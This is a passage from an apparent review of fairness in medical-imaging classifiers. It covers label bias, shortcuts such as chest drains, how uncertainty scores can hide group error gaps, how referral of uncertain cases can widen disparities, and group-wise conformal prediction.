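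Stanley and colleagues ran a similar experiment on mammograms, with scanner manufacturers as the groups. The task was to tell dense breasts from less dense ones, and a network could recognise the manufacturer perfectly. The team relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest category as not dense, in one group at a time. Relabelling Fujifilm images, which made up 2.7% of the data, reduced sensitivity for that group from 0.923 to 0.750 and barely changed the results for the other two manufacturers. When the team assigned images to groups at random, so that no network could recognise the groups, the same relabelling had almost no effect. The experiment tested scanner manufacturers rather than race, but the mechanism requires only that a network can recognise the group.

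The experiments show that biased labels cause errors in recognisable groups, and the formula implies that these errors can be confident. Neither team reports how confident the networks were when they were wrong, so somebody should measure it.

Models trained to find disease also carry information about race. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict race from the internal features of a chest X-ray network, and it reached an AUROC of 0.77. Of the five features with the most influence on the diagnosis of an enlarged heart, two pushed the prediction in opposite directions for different racial groups. The largest racial gap in their performance measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged 8.7 points over four conditions. But that measure depends on how common a disease is, and an enlarged heart was recorded for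 18.3% of Black patients' images and 11.5% of White patients', so the gap may partly reflect prevalence.

Mottez and colleagues doubt that label errors explain the gap, because eight radiologists disagreed about equally often on White (9.6%) and Asian (8.7%) patients. This evidence is weak because they report no figure for Black patients, and because radiologists can agree with each other and still all miss the same cases.

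### Test labels with the same bias

Comparing the model's answers with recorded diagnoses should expose a confident mistake, but only if the records are right. Suppose 100 patients in group B have the disease, but doctors recorded 25 of them as healthy. If a model trained on such records misses the same 25, its sensitivity is 100% when measured against the records (75 of 75), but its true sensitivity is 75%. The model also looks well calibrated, because its confident "healthy" answers match the records. The auditor would calculate an overconfidence near zero and conclude, from the identity at the start of this section, that the confidence gap could be trusted.

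Biased labels can also do harm when developers use them to choose the classification threshold. Stanley and colleagues set theirs so that 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" would count as false positives. When the label bias was in the largest group, images from Hologic scanners, many of the validation images labelled "not dense" were actually dense. The network classified them as dense, which counted as false positives, so the threshold had to be higher to keep the rate at 10%. With this threshold, the network's sensitivity for Hologic images was 0.518, compared with 0.898 with a threshold based on correct validation labels.

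Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, call the effect of biased test labels a "biased ruler". They trained networks to outline faces in photographs and deliberately shrank the labelled outlines for some of the women. They scored each network's outline by dividing its overlap with the label by the total area the two cover. As the share of women with shrunken labels rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in scores between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the altered labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the correct ones. A developer with only the altered labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

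Another test used the model's confidence to detect biased labels. The software splits the images into five parts and predicts each part with a network trained on the other four, so that no network is tested on its own training images. It then marks the pixels where a confident prediction differs from the label. With no altered outlines, it marked 3.1% of the relevant area for women. This rose to 9.3% when a quarter of the women's outlines were altered and 15.0% when half were, while the figure for men stayed around 3%.

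Using confidence this way works only while enough correct labels remain for the network to learn from. When the team altered all the women's outlines, the signal weakened because the network had learned the wrong boundary and its predictions no longer conflicted with the labels. On close-up images of skin lesions, the software marked 27.2% of the area on darker skin and 13.9% on lighter skin before anyone had altered a label. The gap could mean that the outlines are worse on darker skin, but Parikh and colleagues note that the images may be harder or the annotators' styles may differ. Comparing groups also requires knowing which group each image belongs to.

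### Shortcuts

Even with perfect labels, a model can learn to rely on something other than the disease. The standard example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray and predicts a collapsed lung well in the training data, but a patient with an undiagnosed collapsed lung won't have a drain.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a DenseNet on images in which 75% of those with a collapsed lung showed a drain and 75% of those without a collapsed lung did not. When the model had to tell collapsed lungs with a drain from healthy lungs without one, its AUROC was 0.995. When only the healthy lungs had drains, its AUROC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. The model gave a healthy lung with a drain a higher score than a collapsed lung without one about 77% of the time.

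Kina and Petersen regard this as a calibration problem. If the training data has equal numbers of collapsed and healthy lungs, three quarters of the images with a drain show a collapsed lung, as do one quarter of those without. A model that is well calibrated in each group must reflect these rates in its scores. An auditor could therefore check calibration separately for patients with and without drains, on data like the training data, and find nothing wrong. The errors appear when the model is used on patients for whom the drain is no longer informative. It then overestimates the risk for those with a drain and underestimates it for those without, so it can confidently classify an untreated patient with a collapsed lung as healthy.

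The remedy is to recalibrate both groups as if the disease were equally common in each. The adjustment is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. If $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ with the disease in training and $\pi^*$ is the common share, the new score $r'$ follows from the old score $r$ by

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g} \times \frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}$$

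With $\pi^* = 0.5$, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.25 for a patient with a drain and 0.75 for one without. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate curve to each group on reweighted validation images. This raised the AUROC of 0.23 to 0.73, so the network must already have contained information about the lung. However, AUROC fell to 0.73 on images where the drain pointed to the right answer.

Ordinary recalibration, which applies one curve to everyone, could not have changed the AUROC because it never ranks an image above one that used to score higher. The new method keeps the order within each group but shifts the groups' scores relative to each other, which requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

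Ensembles probably wouldn't expose the shortcut. Kina and Petersen trained the DenseNet ten times, and the AUROC of 0.23 had a standard deviation of only 0.017. Ten networks that are all this wrong must get many of the same rankings wrong, so the spread between them would give little warning. Large pretrained networks still relied on the drain, but less. One of them, MedImageInsight, had an AUROC of 0.64 when the drain was misleading, and recalibration raised this to 0.89. These numbers are rough because the test sets had 100 images each and another network supplied many of the drain labels.

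Chest drains can produce a racial gap in a model's sensitivity even if the model doesn't recognise race. Suppose a model catches 95% of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 40% in those without. If 80% of group A's cases have a drain when the X-ray is taken, but only 50% of group B's do, sensitivity is 84% for A and 67.5% for B.

Race can also act as a shortcut. If a disease is more common in one group at the training hospital, a model that recognises the group can raise its scores for everyone in it. At a hospital where the disease is equally common in both groups, those higher scores would be wrong, but nothing would lower the model's confidence.

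A hospital may find shortcuts like the drain easier to correct than label bias, because software can look for a drain in the image without knowing the patient's race. But somebody first has to suspect that the model relies on the drain, and fitting the two curves still requires images with confirmed diagnoses.

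## Can two groups have equal uncertainty and unequal errors, or the reverse?

Both can happen. A model can have the same uncertainty scores and the same overall error rate in two groups, yet raise more than four times as many false alarms in one of them. It can also be less certain about one group only because that group's images are harder to read.

### Two groups with identical entropy

Suppose a model gives each image a score $s$, the logarithm of the odds of disease. A score of 0 means a 50% probability of disease, and the model classifies every image scoring above 0 as diseased. Half the patients in each group have the disease. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and group B's scores are one point higher than group A's throughout.

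| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, healthy images | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean score, diseased images | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average of one minus largest probability | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Total error | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Sensitivity | 69.1% | 93.3% |

AUROC is the same because the healthy and diseased curves are 2 points apart in both groups. The uncertainty is the same because B's scores mirror A's, so a score of −1.2 is as common in A as 1.2 is in B. Entropy and one minus the largest probability depend only on a score's distance from 0, so each has the same distribution in both groups, not just the same average.

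Overconfidence doesn't separate the groups either. Mean confidence is 0.74 and accuracy 0.81 in both, so the model is slightly too cautious about everyone. The difference lies in the direction of its mistakes. For two bell curves with means $m_0$ (healthy) and $m_1$ (diseased), a standard deviation of 1 and equal prevalence, the true log-odds of disease at score $s$ are

$$(m_1 - m_0)\,s - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m_1^2 - m_0^2\right)$$

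which gives $2s + 1$ for group A and $2s - 1$ for group B. When the model puts the risk at 50%, the true risk is 73% in A and 27% in B. It underestimates risk in one group and overestimates it in the other, but entropy is the same for a probability of 0.3 as for 0.7, so the sign is lost.

The model's average predicted risk does keep the sign. It is 0.41 in A and 0.59 in B, and an auditor who knew the groups could calculate it without diagnoses. But the higher average in B could also mean the disease is more common there, and only diagnoses could rule that out.

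Setting a separate threshold for each group would remove the gap. With a threshold of −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, both groups have a false positive rate of 15.9% and a sensitivity of 84.1%. To apply these thresholds, the hospital needs to know each patient's group.

The exact match in uncertainty depends on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients. If only one patient in ten has the disease and the curves don't move, average uncertainty is 0.22 in A and 0.30 in B. The total error rate is 9.1% in A and 28.4% in B, so the group with higher uncertainty now also has more errors. But the model still misses 31% of diseased patients in A and only 7% in B, so an auditor who used uncertainty to look for missed disease would investigate the wrong group.

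### Chest X-ray models with similar ranking and different false alarms

Real chest X-ray models show something close to this pattern. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Mahshad Lotfinia and colleagues took 13 public encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and fitted a simple classifier on top for each disease or finding, leaving the encoders unchanged. This produced 133 models: 117 for chest X-rays (nine encoders and 13 findings), eight for skin lesions and eight for glaucoma. The 702,206 images came from ten datasets. Each model used a single threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of the validation images that showed disease.

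Two chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, record race, and each comes from one US hospital. For every model, the team calculated the difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. They estimated how large this difference would be by chance by resampling the test patients 1,000 times, keeping all of each patient's images together.

| Test patients | Models with a significant AUROC gap | Models with a significant false positive gap | Median false positive gap | Gap expected by chance |
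|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 11.8 points | 3.8 points |
| CheXpert | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 5.9 points | 2.9 points |
| All hospitals pooled | 40 of 117 | 117 of 117 | 21.0 points | 3.0 points |

The pooled row is misleading because it mixes racial differences with differences between hospitals. All the Hispanic or Latino test patients came from MIMIC-CXR, and about three quarters of the Asian test patients came from CheXpert.

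A shift in a group's scores should raise or lower both its false positive rate and its sensitivity, and the two did move together to some extent. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the fewest false positives also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of 117 models; about 29 would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Among patients under 40, Hispanic or Latino patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. The pattern was weaker in CheXpert (48 models, against 39 expected), and the sensitivity gaps were not significant at either hospital.

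The AUROC results don't prove that the models rank every group equally well. In MIMIC-CXR, the median gap was 0.060, and a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, so a real difference of a few hundredths could easily have gone undetected. The 117 models were also tested on the same patients, so their results are not independent.

Changing the encoder made little difference to the false positive gap. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders, some on data with equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and also tried one with random weights. The median gap within hospitals was 9.2 points for the public encoders, 9.6 with race-balanced training and 9.3 with random weights. Because the gap was just as wide with random weights, it probably doesn't come from what an encoder learned about race. The team suggests that hospitals examine each group's threshold before retraining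 a model, but did not test this.

For age, by contrast, the AUROC gap between groups within hospitals was significant in 64 of the 117 chest X-ray models, so changing the threshold alone would not make those models equally good for everyone. For skin lesions, no gap by skin type was significant on any measure, but an AUROC gap would have had to exceed about 0.07 to reach significance.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, had found the same contrast in a network in which they trained all the weights. On 1,757 MIMIC-CXR images, the rate of false "no finding" results differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC did not. A false positive here means that the model declares an ill patient free of disease, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. The study extends the evidence to another type of model but not to another hospital.

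None of this work measured uncertainty, so any conclusion about uncertainty scores is an inference. If the racial gaps come mainly from shifted scores, and most patients don't have the finding, the group with lower scores should look more certain, as group A does when disease is rare. That lower-scoring group would also have fewer false alarms and more missed disease. But real score distributions also differ in shape, and these models' thresholds were not at 50%, where entropy is highest, so the size and even the direction of the effect could vary from one finding to the next. Anyone with the models' outputs could check whether it does.

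*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how much errors can change while uncertainty stays the same. The researchers kept one chest X-ray model's scores and changed only the thresholds for the rarest findings. They chose the new thresholds to catch as many cases as possible in the worst-served group, while requiring at least 5% of positive calls to be correct. On 1,500 images from the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR, the share of rare findings missed in the worse-served sex fell from 51% to 16%. The model's probabilities did not change, so any uncertainty score computed from them would also stay the same.

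The drawback was a roughly eightfold increase in rare findings flagged, from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies. These results rest on only 56 positive labels. On 78,946 images from MIMIC-CXR, the same change lowered the miss rate in the worst-served racial group only from 95% to 88%.

### Harder cases in one group

Conversely, one group can have higher average uncertainty even when the model's error rate for each condition is the same in both groups. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of common conditions and 30% of rare ones in every group, and its uncertainty matches these rates. If rare conditions make up 10% of group C's cases and 40% of group D's, average uncertainty is 7.5% in C and 15% in D. An auditor comparing the averages would see twice as much uncertainty in D, although patients with the same condition face the same risk of error in either group. Fitzpatrick17k could easily produce such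 a result, because the conditions in its photographs differ between light and dark skin.

Case mix (the make-up of a group by disease, severity and age) can change error rates too. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) trained one network on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR. They set one threshold for all patients so that 20% of those without a given label would be false positives. For the label "no finding", the false-positive rate for Black patients was 3 percentage points above 20% in CheXpert and 5 points above it in MIMIC-CXR.

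Black patients in these datasets were younger on average, and a larger share of them had no finding. Glocker and colleagues therefore drew new test sets in which the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. The gap for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert and shrank greatly in MIMIC-CXR. When they tested each network on the other hospital's images, the original gaps largely remained. This also suggests that the gaps depended more on the test patients than on what the networks had learned.

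But adjusting for case mix did not remove every difference between groups. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the network still had lower sensitivity and fewer false positives for Black patients on the adjusted test sets. In CheXpert, its AUROC was also lower for Black patients, so it was worse at detecting the condition in them.

Anatomy may also make some images harder to classify. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) gives the example of breast or fat tissue that obscures part of a recording. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) asks whether a model is unfair if its task is intrinsically harder in one group. It also cites experiments on chest X-rays in which performance gaps between men and women seemed to come from the datasets rather than physiology. Possible causes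 include label errors and differences in recording quality. It is therefore better to test whether anatomy explains a gap than to assume it does.

Some apparent differences between groups are due to chance, especially when patients have several images each. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that no real racial difference remained, and repeated their tests. When they treated every image as independent, 52% of the tests for a false positive gap had a p-value below 0.05. When they resampled whole patients, this fell to 5%, the rate expected when there is no real difference. Two X-rays of the same person probably have similar uncertainty scores too, so a comparison of average uncertainty needs the same precaution.

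### Fairness defined as equal uncertainty

In *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023) call a model fair if its average uncertainty is the same in every group. In practice, they divide one group's average by the other's and accept ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. They show by example, though not with medical images, that a model can pass this test and fail the usual tests based on errors, or the reverse.

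| Test | Groups compared | Accuracy | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulation | Group 0 / group 1 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.493 / 0.105 |
| Third simulation | Group 0 / group 1 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.335 / 0.323 |
| Depression, from video and sound | Women / men | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
| Criminal reoffending | Black / White | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.231 / 0.158 |

The depression detector is the most useful of these for judging whether uncertainty can reveal bias, because it is an ensemble of five networks tested on real people. It was wrong far more often about women, but its uncertainty was the same for both sexes. When the team used only the sound, it was again wrong more often about women (accuracy was 0.63, against 0.75 for men), but this time its uncertainty was also higher for them (0.31, against 0.24). Kuzucu and colleagues suspect that women's recordings lost more information because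 they were longer and the dataset's creators had cut long videos short. Whether the same uncertainty score revealed the accuracy gap therefore depended on the input, even though the people were the same.

In the reoffending data, accuracy was nearly equal for Black and White defendants, but the errors were in opposite directions, as in the shifted-score example. The false positive rate was 34% for Black defendants and 10% for White defendants, and the model missed 25% of Black reoffenders and 66% of White reoffenders. Uncertainty was higher for Black defendants, so opposite errors don't always cancel out in the uncertainty score. However, an auditor still could not tell from the score which kind of error affected each group.

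The first simulation is weaker evidence of unfairness than you would expect from its ratio of almost 5. With two classes, this measure of uncertainty can't exceed 0.5, so a value of 0.493 means that the model's average confidence in group 0 was at most about 0.56, even though it was right 95% of the time. Kuzucu and colleagues attribute the high value to aleatoric uncertainty. But by their formulas, the two classes in that group don't overlap, so there was no real ambiguity and the model was underconfident about points close to its boundary.

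Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, set a different standard. Their benchmark covers ten datasets on subjects such as income, credit and exam results, again without images. It requires uncertainty to be accurate, whether or not it is equal. For an outcome $y$, a patient's data $x$ and group $a$, the estimated standard deviation $\sigma$ should satisfy

$$\text{Var}(y \mid x, a) = \sigma^2$$

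If outcomes are less predictable in one group, the model should be less certain about that group, and forcing equal uncertainty would do harm. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.70 in a group with ambiguous images and 0.95 in another. If a developer sets both to 0.85 without changing any answers, the model becomes overconfident by 0.15 in the first group and underconfident by 0.10 in the second. Doctors would see the same confidence for both groups and put too much trust in the answers for the group that most needs a second opinion. Kuzucu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the estimates to be similar does not necessarily change the real uncertainties.

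The benchmark also requires consistency, meaning that a harmless change to the training settings should not change the uncertainty much. Rosenblatt and Witter varied the depth of their models built from decision trees while keeping accuracy similar. Some people's uncertainty changed drastically under one published score, which is based on how many ensemble members disagree. The spread between members and a simple score based on the predicted probability were much steadier. An auditor would want to see a difference between groups persist under such a change before treating it as a finding about patients.

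### Is higher uncertainty itself a harm?

Ambiguous images can lead to extra appointments, delays and biopsies, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Researchers disagree about whether it is unfair when one group has more of these images than another, and about who should fix the gap.

Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, propose equalising only the errors that come from the model's lack of knowledge, and not those that come from ambiguity in the data. To tell the two apart, they train several classifiers with similar accuracy and look for cases where the classifiers disagree. In one illustration, two classifiers are both 80% accurate but disagree on 29% of cases. One group's false positive rate is 32 points higher than the other's under the first classifier and 25 points lower under the second, so which group is worse off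 depends on which classifier is used. Equalising all false positives lowers accuracy to 68%, because it changes the predictions for people whose cases were clear.

Exempting errors on which all the classifiers agree from correction makes sense if those errors are unavoidable. Ali and colleagues assume they are, provided that the classifiers are flexible enough. But networks trained on the same biased labels can all make the same avoidable mistake. The method would then exempt that mistake from correction, which is a serious weakness for medical images.

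Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, make a similar distinction but call both parts discrimination. They estimate the best accuracy any classifier could reach under a given fairness requirement, with unlimited data and computing power. This limit reflects aleatoric discrimination, and the gap between a real model and the limit is epistemic discrimination. On standard tables of personal data, existing fairness methods came close to the limit. When one group had more missing values than another, the limit fell and the methods became much less effective.

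Missing values weaken the case for ignoring aleatoric uncertainty, because better information about each patient can sometimes reduce it. If one group's clinic has an old scanner, the blur is part of the data the model receives. Ali and colleagues' rule would ignore the resulting errors, even though the patients would be worse off because of a decision about equipment.

So unequal uncertainty can be a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model is unfair. The clinic could use a better machine to rescan some patients with high uncertainty scores. If their scores fell sharply, this would suggest that much of the uncertainty came from the images and not from the patients' anatomy. The clinic could run this test without waiting for diagnoses.

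## Does sending uncertain cases to a doctor narrow or widen the gap?

Sending uncertain cases to a doctor narrows the gap if the model gives high uncertainty scores to most of its mistakes in the group it serves worse. It can widen the gap if those mistakes get low scores. Researchers have seen both outcomes, in one case on the same images with different training methods.

### A curve for each group

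A hospital sets up referral by choosing an uncertainty threshold, and a stricter threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases left to the model. Studies often plot accuracy against coverage only for all patients together. In a simulation in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, the model was right 92.4% of the time with no referral, 95.1% with 10% of cases referred and 98.2% with 20%. Averages like these can hide a much higher error rate in a small group.

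An invented example with 1,000 patients shows how the average can improve while the gap widens:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong predictions | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Accuracy before referral | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Patients referred | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong predictions among those referred | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong predictions that remain | 18 | 22 | 40 |
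| Accuracy on remaining patients | 97.5% | 72.5% | 95% |

Referral raises average accuracy by 7 points but widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 25. It catches 80% of the mistakes in group A and only 27% of those in group B, even though the referral rates look fair because the hospital refers a fifth of each group. Group B has a tenth of the patients, and its share of the mistakes rises from 25% before referral to 55% after.

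### When the confident predictions are wrong

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Erik Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) plots a separate curve for each group in five datasets. In each dataset, an irrelevant feature is usually found with a particular correct answer, and each group is one combination of a correct answer and a value of that feature. (This study is unrelated to the label experiments by Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker.)

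| Dataset | Size | Task | Irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | Blond hair or not | Sex |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photographs | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CivilComments | 448,000 online comments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity |
| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence implies the other | Negation words |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs or not | Support device, such as a chest drain |

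The X-rays are the only medical images, and the groups are not defined by race. The team chose the training images so that 90% had both a device and fluid or had neither. The model tended to do worst on patients with fluid but no device, a group that accounted for 5,467 of the 112,100 training images.

Average accuracy rose with referral on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy also rose, from 65% to 75%, when the model kept only half the cases. But accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose slightly at some thresholds and fell at others. Dropout scores gave similar results, but the worst group improved even less on X-rays.

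Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which combines a prediction's confidence with whether it is right. If a two-answer model gives its chosen answer a probability $p$, its confidence is

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The margin $m$ is $c$ for a right prediction and $-c$ for a wrong one, so a confident mistake has a large negative margin. With a threshold $\tau$, the hospital refers every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Accuracy on the rest is

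$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}$$

"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" proves a rule for groups whose margins are symmetric around their mean. As the threshold gets stricter, a group's accuracy on the cases the model still classifies rises steadily if it was at least 50% before referral, and falls steadily if it was lower. The proof also requires the logarithm of the cumulative distribution to be concave below the mean, which is true of the bell curve and many other distributions.

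Three bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 illustrate the rule:

| Mean margin | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, confidence below 73% referred | Accuracy, confidence below 88% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 90.0% | 95.4% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 63.9% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 36.1% | 31.8% |

In the last row, most of the confident predictions are wrong, so removing the uncertain ones leaves a higher share of errors. The middle group improves but barely catches up with the top group, even though the stricter threshold sends 67% of the middle group's cases to a doctor and only 38% of the top group's.

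When a group consists only of patients who have the disease, the model's accuracy on that group is its sensitivity, which can be below 50%. DeepDerm's sensitivity on the DDI images, for example, was above 50% for light skin and well below 50% for dark skin. If its margins, measured from its decision threshold, were roughly bell-shaped, the theorem predicts that referral would raise sensitivity among the remaining light-skinned patients and lower it among the remaining dark-skinned ones, but this is not a measured result.

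The rule can fail when margins are lopsided, as real ones often are. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a model for images of the digestive tract whose sensitivity was only 0.461. On the 25% of cases with the lowest uncertainty, sensitivity rose to 0.611, presumably because the margins of the abnormal images weren't symmetric. Conversely, the worst group in the chest X-ray data started above 50%, but its accuracy eventually fell because its margins had a long tail of confident mistakes.

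### How often the worse-served group needs referral

Referral may help one group more than the other even when both improve. Jones and colleagues compared real referral with a hypothetical system that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, without regard to group. Real referral did substantially worse than the hypothetical system for the worst-performing group.

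They also derive a condition that referral must meet to match the yardstick at every threshold. If $f(0)$ is the density of a group's margins at zero and $e$ is its error rate before referral, and both groups start above 50% accuracy, then

$$\frac{f_B(0)}{f_A(0)} \ge \frac{e_B}{e_A}$$

for the worse-served group B. The density at zero determines how quickly a group loses cases as the hospital starts to refer the least certain ones. If the model is wrong about 30% of group B and 10% of group A, the first referrals must therefore take at least three times as large a share of B's patients as of A's. A hospital that insisted on equal referral rates would fail this condition.

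As a remedy, they tested group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), a training method that minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. With this training, the groups had more similar accuracy before any cases were referred, and the worst group's accuracy improved consistently with referral, though it still fell slightly short of the yardstick on X-rays and Waterbirds. The method needs group labels for the training images but not for new patients.

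### Skin lesions in older and younger patients

In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel tested group DRO and a simpler method, data balancing. Their main experiment used about 25,000 close-up images of skin lesions from ISIC 2019, with eight possible diagnoses. They grouped patients by age (under 60, and 60 or over) rather than by skin tone. Each age group had 1,985 test images with the same mix of diagnoses. The researchers trained three networks, ran each 20 times with dropout, and used the entropy of the averaged predictions as the uncertainty score.

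| Training method | Accuracy, 60 or over | Accuracy, under 60 | Melanomas recognised, 60 or over | Melanomas recognised, under 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.7% | 76.8% | 75.1% | 64.6% |
| Balanced | 77.3% | 76.7% | 75.1% | 74.4% |
| Group DRO | 79.6% | 78.4% | 80.0% | 68.2% |

For the ordinary model, removing uncertain cases raised accuracy in both age groups and narrowed the gap between them, overall and for melanoma. The model made more mistakes in one group but was usually less certain about them, which is what an auditor would hope for.

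Balancing gave both age groups the same number of training images for each diagnosis. This cut the initial accuracy gap from 1.9 points to 0.6, but the gap then grew as the team removed uncertain cases. Accuracy still rose in both groups, so the growing gap would not have been visible in an average curve. With group DRO, the gap shrank for some diagnoses but grew slightly for some of the rare ones.

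The overall accuracy gaps could be due to chance. Even the ordinary model's gap is only 1.9 points, and with 1,985 images per group, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 10.5-point melanoma gap is much less likely to be chance. It probably arose because moles outnumbered melanomas by seven to one in the younger patients' training images, while the older patients' images included slightly more melanomas than moles. A model that detected signs of age could learn from this imbalance to predict "mole" more often for younger patients, and balancing removed the imbalance.

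Balancing also discarded more than half the training data. The balanced model was trained on 4,166 images per age group, or 8,332 in total, compared with 18,850 for the ordinary model. (The main text gives 7,251 per group, but that figure is from a separate experiment on sex.) The smaller training set alone may have made the uncertainty scores worse. Training an ordinary model on 8,332 randomly chosen images would have separated the effect of size from the effect of balance.

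The loss of data also narrowed some gaps by making the model worse for both groups. For squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the training images fell from 522 to 104. The ordinary model recognised 20 of 24 test cases in older patients and 13 of 24 in younger ones, a gap of 7 cases. The balanced model recognised only 4 in older patients and 5 in younger ones, a gap of 1.

The team repeated the comparison on two kinds of brain scan. The first task was outlining tumours, with patients grouped by whether their tumours were large or small. The software removed uncertain voxels (three-dimensional pixels) instead of whole cases, which narrowed the gap for the whole tumour with the ordinary and group DRO models but widened it with the balanced one. The second task was predicting two clinical scores in Alzheimer's disease, with patients grouped as under 70 or 70 and over. Referral narrowed the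 ordinary model's gap for one score but not the other. It widened the balanced model's gap for both scores and narrowed group DRO's. In each task, the balanced model again had far less training data (60 scans instead of 198 for tumours, and 326 instead of 603 for Alzheimer's).

None of these groups is defined by race. The closest evidence on race is Lu and colleagues' mammography study, in which the disparity grew under all four uncertainty scores.

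### Prediction sets and what they guarantee

Instead of a yes-or-no referral decision, conformal prediction gives the doctor a set of possible diagnoses. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The hospital collects calibration images, which have confirmed diagnoses and played no part in training. For each one, the software computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
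2. It sorts these scores and finds a cutoff. For a 90% guarantee with 999 images, the cutoff is the 900th smallest score.
3. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis for which one minus the probability is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

With $n$ calibration images and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the chance that the set $C(X)$ contains the right diagnosis $Y$ satisfies

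$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper limit also assumes no tied scores. The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, as long as new patients come from the same population as the calibration images. But it is an average over all patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a hypothetical clinic with 95% white and 5% Black patients, where a 90% guarantee could mean set coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients.

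*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) explains that no method can usefully guarantee exact coverage for every individual patient without assumptions about the data. A hospital can guarantee coverage for each of a few known groups by calculating a separate cutoff for each one. This requires demographic labels, both to sort the calibration images and to choose the right cutoff for each new patient. Small groups are also a problem, because with eight or fewer calibration images in a group, the software must list every diagnosis to guarantee 90% coverage.

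Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, tried separate cutoffs for each skin type on Fitzpatrick17k, with its 114 conditions. They used two versions of conformal prediction, one of which penalises long sets. At the 90% level, the differences between skin types were:

| Method | Disparity in set coverage | Disparity in set size |
|---|---|---|
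| Standard, one cutoff | 0.026 | 3.5 |
| Standard, cutoff by skin type | 0.024 | 9.7 |
| With length penalty, one cutoff | 0.026 | 3.6 |
| With length penalty, cutoff by skin type | 0.022 | 9.1 |

(The team describes these as average differences between pairs of groups, but the printed formula divides by the number of groups instead of pairs. The comparison between rows is therefore safer than the values themselves.)

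Separate cutoffs barely evened out set coverage and more than doubled the differences in set size. The sets were larger for types 1 and 6. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because cancers were more common among type 1 images and type 6 made up only about 4% of the data. They think the larger differences accurately reflect how the groups differ, but a doctor would still have a longer list to work through for patients with skin types 1 and 6.

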